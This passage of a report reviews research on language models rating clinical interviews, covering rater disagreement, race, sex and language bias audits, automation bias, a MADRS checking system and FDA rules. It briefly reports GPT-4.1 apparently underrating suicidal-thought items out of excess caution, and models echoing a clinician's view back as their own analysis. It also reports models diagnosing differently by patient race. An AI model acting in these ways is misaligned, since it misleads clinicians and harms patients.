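Much clinical disagreement may just be the result of inattention or poor training, in which case keeping it means keeping mistakes. The cardiovascular ratings support this explanation, since a spreadsheet reproduced most of the answers that the doctors had disagreed about. The explanation is weaker for the written psychiatric cases, where more training and experience didn't significantly improve agreement.

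Inattention and ambiguity should also produce different patterns of disagreement. A careless rater will disagree with others on easy and hard texts alike, while ambiguity should divide careful raters mainly on certain texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide a way to check this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three of them, all PhD students, classified texts from 14 political science studies, as did 13 models and 165 paid online workers. For two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy, they also recruited five subject experts. The experts separately classified 20 texts per study, the ten the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

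| How often two raters from the same group agreed | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Online workers | 60% | 66% |

Each question had two possible answers, so raters answering at random would agree half the time. The experts agreed only slightly more often than that on the texts where the models disagreed, though they were nearly unanimous on the others. The online workers disagreed about as much on both kinds of text, as inattentive raters would. The experts' agreement rates matched the students', so expertise didn't remove the disagreement.

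Poor instructions explain some of the disagreement among human raters better than inattention does. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then classified the same texts again. Agreement among the three of them (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules may have brought their views closer together, but most of the recent models also agreed more with them under the new rules.

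Clinicians could separate these causes in the same way. They would first clarify the scoring guide and rate the texts again, which should remove disagreements about the rules. Each clinician would then rate some texts a second time without knowing they were repeats. A clinician who switches between 0 and 2 is probably inconsistent, while two clinicians who each repeat their own score have a real difference of opinion.

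### Using models to find ambiguous cases

The experts' results suggest a cheap way to find texts that need more human readers. A service could have several models score every transcript and send those with conflicting scores to two or three clinicians. Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing this while drafting the scoring guide, because contested texts are the most likely to expose gaps in the rules.

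The drop from 93% to 60% rests on only 20 texts in each group, with two or three experts per text. Those texts also came from the ones on which the models agreed most or least, so the contrast would be smaller on ordinary texts. In Kohli's study, which covered many more items, the models' disagreement correlated at only 0.30 with people's disagreement.

Repeated runs of one model are a less dependable substitute. When Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times at a temperature of 1, it changed its answer on 41% of the texts the students disagreed on and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on 2% and 1%, so how consistently it answered was almost no help in identifying the ambiguous texts.

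The method may not transfer to clinical text. The political texts needed a yes-or-no answer, whereas a depression score adds up several graded symptoms. Models can disagree on such a score simply because one rates more harshly than another, as Lin's raters often did. Researchers would need to correct each model's offset before treating disagreement as a sign of a difficult case, and even then deferral left many positive screens undetected. Clinical disagreement may also come from a question the interviewer never asked.

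### Errors that depend on who the patient is

A recurring error is especially harmful if it is concentrated in one group of patients. Researchers usually look for such errors with a counterfactual audit, in which they give a model the same case several times and change only a detail such as the patient's race or sex.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study that reran identical prompts on six models and found that 2.5% to 23.7% of decisions changed. In their own earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. The 9.9% could be mostly noise, but 43.8% is well above the range for identical prompts.

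#### Race and sex

In their pain audit, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each patient was Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. Some prompts stated these traits, and others only implied them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. All differences in pain severity were smaller than one point on a 0–10 scale.

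The opioid results were less certain, since a smaller part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Differences between configurations were far larger. The same White male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's, although software and prompt format may explain part of that range.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten language model configurations using 1,152 invented cases. Half clearly described anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half used vaguer wording, such as "reduced appetite", that could also suggest depression. In these cases, compared with White patients with the same symptoms, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients and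 9.6 times as high for Latine patients. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients, and less than half as high for women as for men.

McCalla and colleagues describe the figure for Black patients as "over 6 times more likely", but it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of White patients got a depression diagnosis, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 6.1 gives odds of about 1.5, which is a probability of 60%, or three times as likely. That is still a very large difference for a change in one line about the patient. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the study shows that the models applied different standards but not which group got the wrong diagnosis.

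The two audits used different models, prompts and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The results may differ because the pain cases were mostly textbook presentations and a patient's identity has more influence when the symptoms leave the diagnosis open. If so, clinics should check subjective ratings most carefully for bias.

Triage studies also give mixed results. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, created 12 versions of each of about 190 real emergency cases and found differences by sex that were larger in some racial groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. Young and Matthews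 cite another triage audit that judged harm by patients' outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority linked to homelessness and psychiatric history, but not to race or language.

#### Language and dialect

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort social media posts, in English and in Chinese translation, into four levels of depression severity. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was almost the same in English (45%) and Chinese (43%), but it underestimated the severity of 43 posts only when they were in Chinese and 11 only when they were in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The translations may have softened some posts, though a different translation method gave broadly similar results.

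The direction of the error varies by model and language. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) found that the same model can lean towards reporting errors in clinical notes in one language and towards judging them error-free in another.

A transcript can still show a patient's dialect after their name and race are removed. Lee and colleagues cite evidence of covert bias against speakers of African American English, but few studies have tested for it directly in clinical ratings. Signs of depression may also differ between groups. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) responds to a study in which Facebook posts predicted depression for White people but not for Black people. De Freitas suggests that Black users may keep depressive feelings for more private settings, in which case a clinical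 interview could still reveal them.

Few interviews are available for checking this. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) counts nine African American and three Hispanic participants with depression in the collection Lin used. Missing one more of the three Hispanic participants would lower a model's sensitivity for that group by 33 percentage points.

#### Clinicians' own biases

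Clinicians aren't a neutral standard either. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which men and women reported similar pain, but 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. In another study, half of the White medical students and residents surveyed believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and the believers gave a Black patient lower pain scores. If a model's pain ratings really don't vary with race, it could be fairer than such clinicians.

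Models' biases can differ from clinicians'. McCalla and colleagues report that clinicians tend to miss anorexia in men, yet the models diagnosed it less often in women. Clinicians have also tended to diagnose schizophrenia in African American patients with symptoms of depression, while the models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients. These comparisons are rough because the clinical evidence comes largely from real patients, while the audits used written cases. A fair test would give clinicians and models the same written cases.

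When one model replaces many clinicians, any bias it has affects everyone it rates, not just one clinician's patients, and there are no colleagues who might notice that its ratings are out of line. A model is easier to audit than a clinician, though, because researchers can show it eight versions of the same patient and it will rate each one without remembering the others.

### Keeping disagreement visible

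A service that uses models can still record where raters differ. The cheapest way is to keep a model's full distribution of scores instead of a single number. Plank recommends comparing such distributions with the spread of human answers, for example by cross-entropy. If p is the share of people who chose each score and q is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy is:

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log₂(q)

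A lower cross-entropy means that the model's probabilities match the clinicians' scores more closely. Suppose ten clinicians rate the patient who turns down football, and five score lost interest as 0 and five as 2. One model gives a probability of 0.97 to a score of 1 and 0.01 to each of the others. Its expected score of 1.02 is close to the clinicians' mean of 1, but its cross-entropy is 6.6 bits. A second model gives 0.45 each to 0 and 2, and 0.05 each to 1 and 3. Its expected score is slightly less accurate, at 1.10, but its cross-entropy is only 1.2 bits, close to the minimum of 1. Comparing only average scores would favour the first model, even though it misses the clinicians' disagreement.

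A model may be confident about a case that splits clinicians, so its probability distribution is not a reliable measure of their disagreement. Several dissimilar models can reveal more, but choosing models from different companies is a poor way to get dissimilar ones. In Kohli's study, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted ratings to find out which models share mistakes. A clinic should also report each model's score separately, since an average would hide the differences between them.

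Individual human ratings are the most direct record of what clinicians disagree about, and the most expensive. Plank suggests keeping them, even if only for a small part of the data, along with details such as each rater's background, reasons and uncertainty. A clinic could have three clinicians independently rate a random sample of transcripts, plus those on which its models disagree. The random sample can catch cases where all the models agree but are wrong.

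A service's statistics can also reflect disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that counts ambiguous cases both ways. If 25 of 100 patients clearly show a symptom, 60 clearly don't and 15 could go either way, the service would report a rate of 25% to 40%. An individual patient's record could show that two clinicians scored lost interest as 0 and one scored it as 2, and that nobody had asked whether the patient still enjoyed football.

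## How a model's rating can support a clinician's, and where this fails

Suppose a clinician would give the patient who turns down football a 0 for lost interest, but first sees that a model gave a 2. The clinician may reread the passage and change the score. The change could correct an oversight, or it could replace a reasonable score with one that reflects the model's tendency to interpret excuses as withdrawal. Clinics can combine the two ratings in several ways, which differ mainly in what the clinician knows before scoring.

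| Arrangement | What happens | Whose judgement is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The model scores the transcript. The clinician sees the score and keeps or changes it. | Only the model's |
| Independent scoring | The clinician and the model score without seeing each other's scores. A person reviews large differences. | Both, until the review |
| Checking | The clinician scores. Software compares the scores with the model's and flags ratings that look wrong. | The clinician's, until a flag prompts a change |
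| Evidence only | The model picks out the passages that bear on each symptom but gives no score. The clinician reads them and scores. | The clinician's, apart from the choice of passages |

Editing the model's ratings seems to take the least clinician time because the form is already completed. If the clinician and the model score independently, the clinician spends as much time as when working alone, plus the time needed to review disagreements. If their HAM-D totals each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the totals will differ by more than 4 points for about a third of patients. Correcting any consistent offset in the model's scores on local patients first would keep that share from growing.

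Checking uses the same two scores, the clinician's and the model's, but treats the model's as the reference. It therefore works only if the model's errors are small compared with the clinician's errors it is meant to find.

### What clinicians gain from good advice

Most experiments on model advice involve diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer and can tell whether a change to someone's answer helped or harmed. Model advice can help beginners a lot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those who used a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't.

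Qualified doctors gained less in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial that randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own on up to six written cases. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The second group's initial answers, made using ordinary resources such as search engines, had scored 75%, but part of their improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as either group.

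The form of the advice can also affect accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without it. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

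Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning probably came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians using a model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. But the size of the benefit varied, and publication bias may have exaggerated it.

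### What they lose to bad advice

An average improvement can hide cases in which the model's advice led to a worse decision. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the model's advice after making their own assessment improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12. One explanation for the worse answers is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

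*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that measured the harm directly by planting errors in a model's recommendations. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, and for half of the doctors, the recommendations on three of those cases contained planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

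Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Every doctor had access to a model, so the trial did not measure how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

An older experiment, *Augmentation or erosion?*, used a task closer to severity rating. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

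#### Counting corrections and reversals

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often only the model is right, how often only the clinician is right, and what the clinician does in each case:

change in accuracy = (only the model right × share of its answers adopted) − (only the clinician right × share of own answers abandoned)

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a model's answer with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

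Only the model was right in 171 of the 736 decisions, and physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them (64%). Only the physician was right in 48, and physicians abandoned their own answer in 17 of those (35%). The first group of changes raised accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 2.3. In six more decisions, physicians dropped a right answer that the model had also given, which brings the net gain to 11.8 points.

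The gain was large mainly because the model was right where the physician was wrong far more often (171 cases) than the reverse (48). If those counts were swapped, the same readiness to change answers would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A clinic can't do this calculation for a score on lost interest unless it has a criterion it trusts for judging which rating is right.

Physicians were more willing to follow the model when they thought at least one source supported its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of its correct answers when they saw such support and 34% when they didn't. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if they saw support for the model's answer and 92% if they didn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have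 been more inclined to see support for it.

These trials used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models would probably give better advice, which would increase the gains, but clinicians may be just as likely to accept a wrong answer when the model gives one.

#### Moving partway towards the advice

A clinician who rates severity doesn't have to accept or reject a score and can move partway towards it. Researchers measure this as the weight of advice:

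weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (advice − first score)

A clinician who scores a patient's HAM-D at 14, sees the model's score of 20 and settles on 17 has moved 3 of the 6 points towards the model, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of adjustment in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI system that was not a language model.

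The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence grew when time was short, but the expert's estimate still counted for slightly more. Experts replaced a correct first estimate with faulty AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Some of them might have changed their answers on a second attempt anyway, which can't be ruled out because no group repeated the task without the AI.

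Giving advice a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it, can be reasonable because averaging two independent and equally accurate scores reduces noise. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people usually give advice too little weight, about 0.3. But a weight of 0.5 is risky when the model repeats the same error. If it scores everyone 3 points too high and clinicians move halfway towards its scores, their own scores rise by 1.5 points, and averaging more clinicians won't remove the error.

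Bad advice can also affect the evidence that clinicians collect afterwards. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective for those patients. Similarly, a clinician who sees a high depression score before an interview might ask more questions about depression and find more symptoms.

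### Suggestions in subjective rating

When a text has several defensible ratings, a suggestion can change the result without anyone making an obvious mistake. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from group conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

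A majority of the people who worked alone chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81% to 87% among people who saw the suggestions, depending on how they were displayed. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38% when the form highlighted those labels.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. People found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident in their work.

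Schroeder and colleagues had no correct labels to compare against, so some of the changes could have been improvements. Clinicians who know a scale well might resist suggestions better than online workers did, although the experienced radiologists' results suggest that expertise gives limited protection.

A suggested score can also discourage a clinician from leaving an item unrated. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement on 35% of questions without AI advice and 1% with it. When correct answers earned money, the rates were 39% without advice and 7% with it. For the patient who turns down football, "not enough information" may be the best answer, but a clinician is less likely to give it if the form already has a 2 filled in.

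### Why agreement after exposure isn't confirmation

Schroeder and colleagues also calculated how accurate GPT-4 would seem if a researcher treated the human labels as correct. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from people choosing labels closer to GPT-4's.

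If clinicians edit a model's scores and keep 90% of them, their clinic might mistakenly report 90% agreement as evidence that the model is accurate. A clinician's signature on each score might satisfy a rule that requires human review, but it wouldn't show what score the clinician would have given alone.

A clinician's agreement supports a model's score only if the clinician would probably have disagreed with a wrong one. Suppose a clinician working alone matches the model 80% of the time when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is right by four. If seeing the model's score raises those figures to 95% and 60%, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

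Clinicians who have seen the same score can't independently confirm each other's ratings either. As in the earlier examples, suppose real differences between patients contribute 16 to the variance of HAM-D scores and clinicians' noise contributes 9. Suppose also that a faulty program gives each patient a random score, with the same average and spread as the clinicians' scores, and two clinicians each move their ratings halfway towards it.

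| Correlation between | Before seeing the program's scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| One clinician and the program | 0 | 0.71 |
| One clinician and patients' real severity | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Both kinds of agreement improve while the ratings get much worse. Clinicians would probably notice random scores, but they could easily miss a model that overrates one symptom or one group of patients. To measure how well a model agrees with clinicians, researchers need ratings from clinicians who haven't seen its scores.

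### Does scoring first keep the clinician independent?

One possible safeguard is for clinicians to record a score before they see the model's. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants either saw the suggestions from the start or never saw them. The nearest evidence is Everett and colleagues' trial, in which the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Physicians who saw the model first scored 3 points higher overall (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

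Those results don't show which order keeps clinicians more independent. The model usually gave good advice, so physicians who followed it closely would tend to score higher. A better test would include wrong scores from the model and compare how often clinicians adopted them in each order. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, and cite a radiology study that found this effect.

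Clinicians who score first can still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered before they saw the model's answer, yet when the model was wrong, they abandoned more than a third of their correct answers. Confidence may offer some protection. In a small study outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had been more confident in their own. But clinicians may have little confidence in their first scores on ambiguous items, where they would most need that protection.

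The stronger reason for clinicians to score first is that it leaves a record. A clinic needs to store both the first and the final scores to measure agreement before clinicians saw the model's rating, calculate the weight of advice and see which patients' scores changed.

The model's score can also depend on the clinician's. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, which were in the same message. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it hadn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can absorb a clinician's view and present it as its own analysis. A physician could mistake this repetition of their own view for independent support.

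A clinic can avoid most of the clinician's influence on the model's rating by giving the model the transcript in a new conversation, without the clinician's scores or notes. Some influence will remain if the clinician also conducted the interview, because an interviewer who suspects depression asks more about it, and the model reads those questions along with the answers.

### A system for checking depression ratings

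Fodor and colleagues built a system that tries to find poor MADRS ratings in drug trials. They had 1,602 recorded interviews in which the raters had followed a standard list of questions, along with the raters' scores and those that reviewers later gave from the recordings. The system works in four steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
2. GPT-4.1 finds the part of the transcript that covers each of the ten MADRS items.
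3. RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on the reviewers' scores, rates each item from 0 to 6.
4. A classifier compares the rater's ten scores with a set of reference scores and decides whether the rating is sound.

On 251 interviews kept for testing, RoBERTa's totals correlated at 0.867 with the reviewers' totals, and its average error was 2.96 points on a scale that runs to 60. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse when it scored the interviews itself, with a correlation of 0.849 and an average error of 4.04 points. It ranked patients better than RoBERTa on most single items but much worse on suicidal thoughts, where its correlation was 0.59 and RoBERTa's was 0.81. Fodor and colleagues suggest that safety restrictions may make GPT-4.1 too cautious on that subject.

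They then evaluated the classifier using 610 interviews, 60 of which had ratings labelled as problematic. They trained it on half of the interviews and tested it on the other half. They did this ten times, with a new random split each time, and the table shows the averages.

| Reference scores | Problem interviews caught, out of 30 | Sound interviews wrongly flagged, out of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' | 24.1 | 12.0 |
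| RoBERTa's | 8.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4.1's | 7.6 | 51.5 |

With RoBERTa's scores as the reference, the system flagged about 44 interviews, and only 8 of them had a problem. Picking 44 interviews at random would have found about 4. A trial with time to review only 44 interviews would therefore do better with the system, but it would still miss nearly three-quarters of the problems.

#### Why a high correlation wasn't enough

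With a correlation of 0.867, the model can usually tell mildly depressed patients from severely depressed ones. Finding a rater's mistake in a single interview is harder, because the model's score for that interview has to be accurate to within a few points.

Suppose a rater gives a patient 25 and the reviewers give 20, a 5-point mistake. If the model gives 23, it differs from the rater by only 2 points, and the system may miss the mistake. For another patient, the rater and the reviewers both give 25 but the model gives 21. The model's 4-point mistake then looks like the rater's.

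The raters' totals also correlated closely with the reviewers' (0.963), which leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.963²). The model's correlation of 0.867 leaves about 25%. If the raters' and the model's errors are independent, roughly three-quarters of the variance in the gap between them comes from the model, so the classifier's data mostly reflected the model's error.

Fodor and colleagues tried to correct for this by ignoring gaps no larger than the model's usual error on each item. Detection got worse, presumably because many of the raters' mistakes were also no larger than the model's usual error.

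#### Why the reviewers' scores did so well

The comparison with the reviewers' scores isn't fair. The problem labels came from differences between the raters' and the reviewers' scores, and the classifier received those same differences when it used the reviewers' scores as the reference. A simple cut-off on the sum of the differences caught as many problem interviews as the classifier. A second team of reviewers could make the comparison fair by scoring the interviews independently and providing the reference scores.

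The reviewers' scores aren't a practical alternative to the model's either, because once a reviewer has listened to an interview and scored it, the trial no longer needs software to decide whether someone should review it. The reviewers' scores also wouldn't reveal any mistake that the rater and the reviewers both made.

Using a model to check clinicians' ratings could make the clinicians less independent over time, even if the model is accurate. Raters who get a flag whenever they differ from the model may learn to score as it does, which would lower the number of flags even if the ratings didn't improve. A trial could check for this by sending some unflagged interviews to reviewers who can't see the model's scores.

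### Passages without a score

Fodor and colleagues' system was much better at finding evidence than at finding mistakes. On 14 interviews the researchers had marked up by hand, GPT-4.1 matched passages to MADRS items with an overall F1 of 0.98. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well, but the open model Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.62.

A clinician could use such a tool to go straight to what a patient said about sleep or appetite, without seeing a score that might influence the rating. The tool could also list symptoms the interviewer never asked about, so someone could ask the patient before scoring. The clinician would still have to judge what the answers meant.

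The task was fairly easy because the interviewers followed a script, and GPT-4.1 had the scripted questions in its prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to leave out passages that were only similar in theme. In the invented interview, "They'd manage fine without me" comes up in an answer about football. The model might therefore not list it under suicidal thoughts, and a clinician who read only the passages selected for that item would miss it.

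Selected passages can also influence a clinician by making one reading look stronger than it is. If a model picks out every gloomy remark and leaves out the patient's plans for the weekend, the clinician may reach the score that the model would have given. In the experiments on advice, people always saw an answer, so the results don't show how strong this effect would be. A clinic could measure it by having some clinicians score the full transcript and others only the passages, then comparing their scores for each symptom.

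## What regulators require of software that rates patients

A company might sell clinics a program that reads the interview with the patient who turns down football and suggests a score of 2 for lost interest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may or may not regulate that program as a medical device, depending on what the program reads, who uses it and what information it gives them.

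In 2016, Congress took some software that supports clinicians' decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or measuring system.
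- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

A supportive tool, in this legal sense, is one whose advice a professional can check and isn't meant to depend on.

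A written transcript probably counts as medical information, because the FDA's definition includes information that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients. But the information's relevance to care must be supported by well-understood and accepted sources. A program that scored anxiety by counting how often an older patient says "erm" might not meet this requirement.

None of the FDA's examples involves software that scores an interview, so the table applies the closest ones by analogy.

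| Software | Likely position | Closest FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a patient's recorded symptoms to a guideline and lists options for a clinician | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis | Treatment options for kidney failure |
| Rates depression from the sound of a patient's voice | Device | Diagnosing bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences |
| Warns a clinician that a patient may be about to attempt suicide | Device | An alarm for stroke or sepsis |
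| Gives a depression score from a transcript to a clinician | Unclear | Predicting the risk of future cardiovascular events |

The last row is unclear because software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction, instead of options, normally counts as a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its cardiovascular example falls under that policy, and a company could argue that a depression score should too. But if one careful clinician would score lost interest as 0 and another as 2, it is hard to call 2 the only appropriate answer. A program that showed both scores, with the passages supporting each, would fit the exclusion better.

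### Can the clinician check the basis?

For the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. The software should also show the clinician what is known and unknown about each patient, including missing information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

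Two examples from the FDA show how much detail it expects. The software for kidney failure names the guideline it follows, explains how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria and points out missing data. The FDA doesn't class it as a device. Another program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA classes this one as a device because the clinician can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient, even though the program identifies the information it took from the patient's record and the clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies.

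By that standard, a program that gave a score of 2 for lost interest and nothing else would fail. It would come closer to passing if it also showed the scoring rules, quoted the remark about football and noted that the interviewer never asked whether the patient still enjoyed it.

It is harder to say whether a large neural network can ever fully meet the condition. In separate draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA says it may not be feasible to explain such a model well enough for users to completely understand the basis of its recommendations. It also warns that badly designed explanations can significantly mislead users. A clinician who doesn't understand the model can still check a sleep score by counting the bad nights in the transcript, but rereading the football remark won't show why the model scored it as withdrawal.

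The word "independently" also has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier comparison of clinic arrangements, because the FDA's condition allows the clinician to see the recommendation first, provided they can then examine its basis. The FDA defines automation bias and takes it into account, particularly for urgent decisions, but the condition is only that the software be intended to let clinicians review that basis. It doesn't require evidence that they actually do, although the FDA says some developers may need to test whether clinicians can.

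If a program meets all four conditions, the company doesn't need the FDA to review its accuracy before selling it. A clinic that buys such a program therefore has to judge the evidence for itself.

### What the FDA asks for when the software is a device

The FDA has marked its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), "not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. For now, companies can use the draft to see what the FDA is likely to want, but it creates no new legal duties.

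#### Repeatability and reproducibility

Under the draft, companies should evaluate both repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". The suggested measures are the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same patient and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If a model's repeated HAM-D scores for one patient have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient is 2.5%. For a mildly ill patient with a mean of 5, the same standard deviation gives 10%. The standard deviation is easier to interpret on a scale that starts at zero.

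The FDA had physical devices in mind, so its main example of reproducibility is measuring the same patient with different operators and different machines. A company that uses a language model would have to decide what to vary instead. Shyr and colleagues varied the prompt to imitate clinicians who approach a case in different ways. Lin's results suggest that a company should also test other answer formats and any replacement model it might use.

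The draft also points out that this kind of study doesn't measure the correct answer, so a company needs separate evidence of validity.

#### Validity

Software that rates depression fits best in the draft's category of devices "similar to survey instruments", which measure less well-defined qualities. The FDA says these devices may need additional evidence of construct validity.

If clinicians supply the reference scores, the company should report:

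- how many clinicians took part, and their qualifications
- what information they saw and which scoring rules they followed
- how the company combined their ratings or settled disagreements
- how much the clinicians varied, and whether that is acceptable for the task

Several of the studies described earlier would need more work to meet every item on that list. Zhu and colleagues' psychosis study, for example, lacks the last item.

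The FDA generally wants the test data to come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity. The people who set the reference scores shouldn't see the device's output, which would prevent the kind of inflated agreement that Schroeder and colleagues found.

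A device can look more accurate than it is if it leaves difficult cases unscored. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the device had got all of those cases wrong. In Lin's deferral analysis, a majority vote was 86% accurate on the 71% of participants it kept. Counting the deferred participants as errors lowers the accuracy to 61% (0.86 × 0.71). This figure is deliberately harsh, since a clinician would assess the deferred patients, but it shows how much the 86% depends on leaving them out.

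For tools that assist clinicians, the draft also calls for evidence on whether clinicians do at least as well with the device as without it. A company could have the same clinicians rate transcripts with and without the model's scores, then compare both sets of ratings with those of a blinded panel. This would measure both the benefits of the model and the harm from relying on it.

#### Later changes

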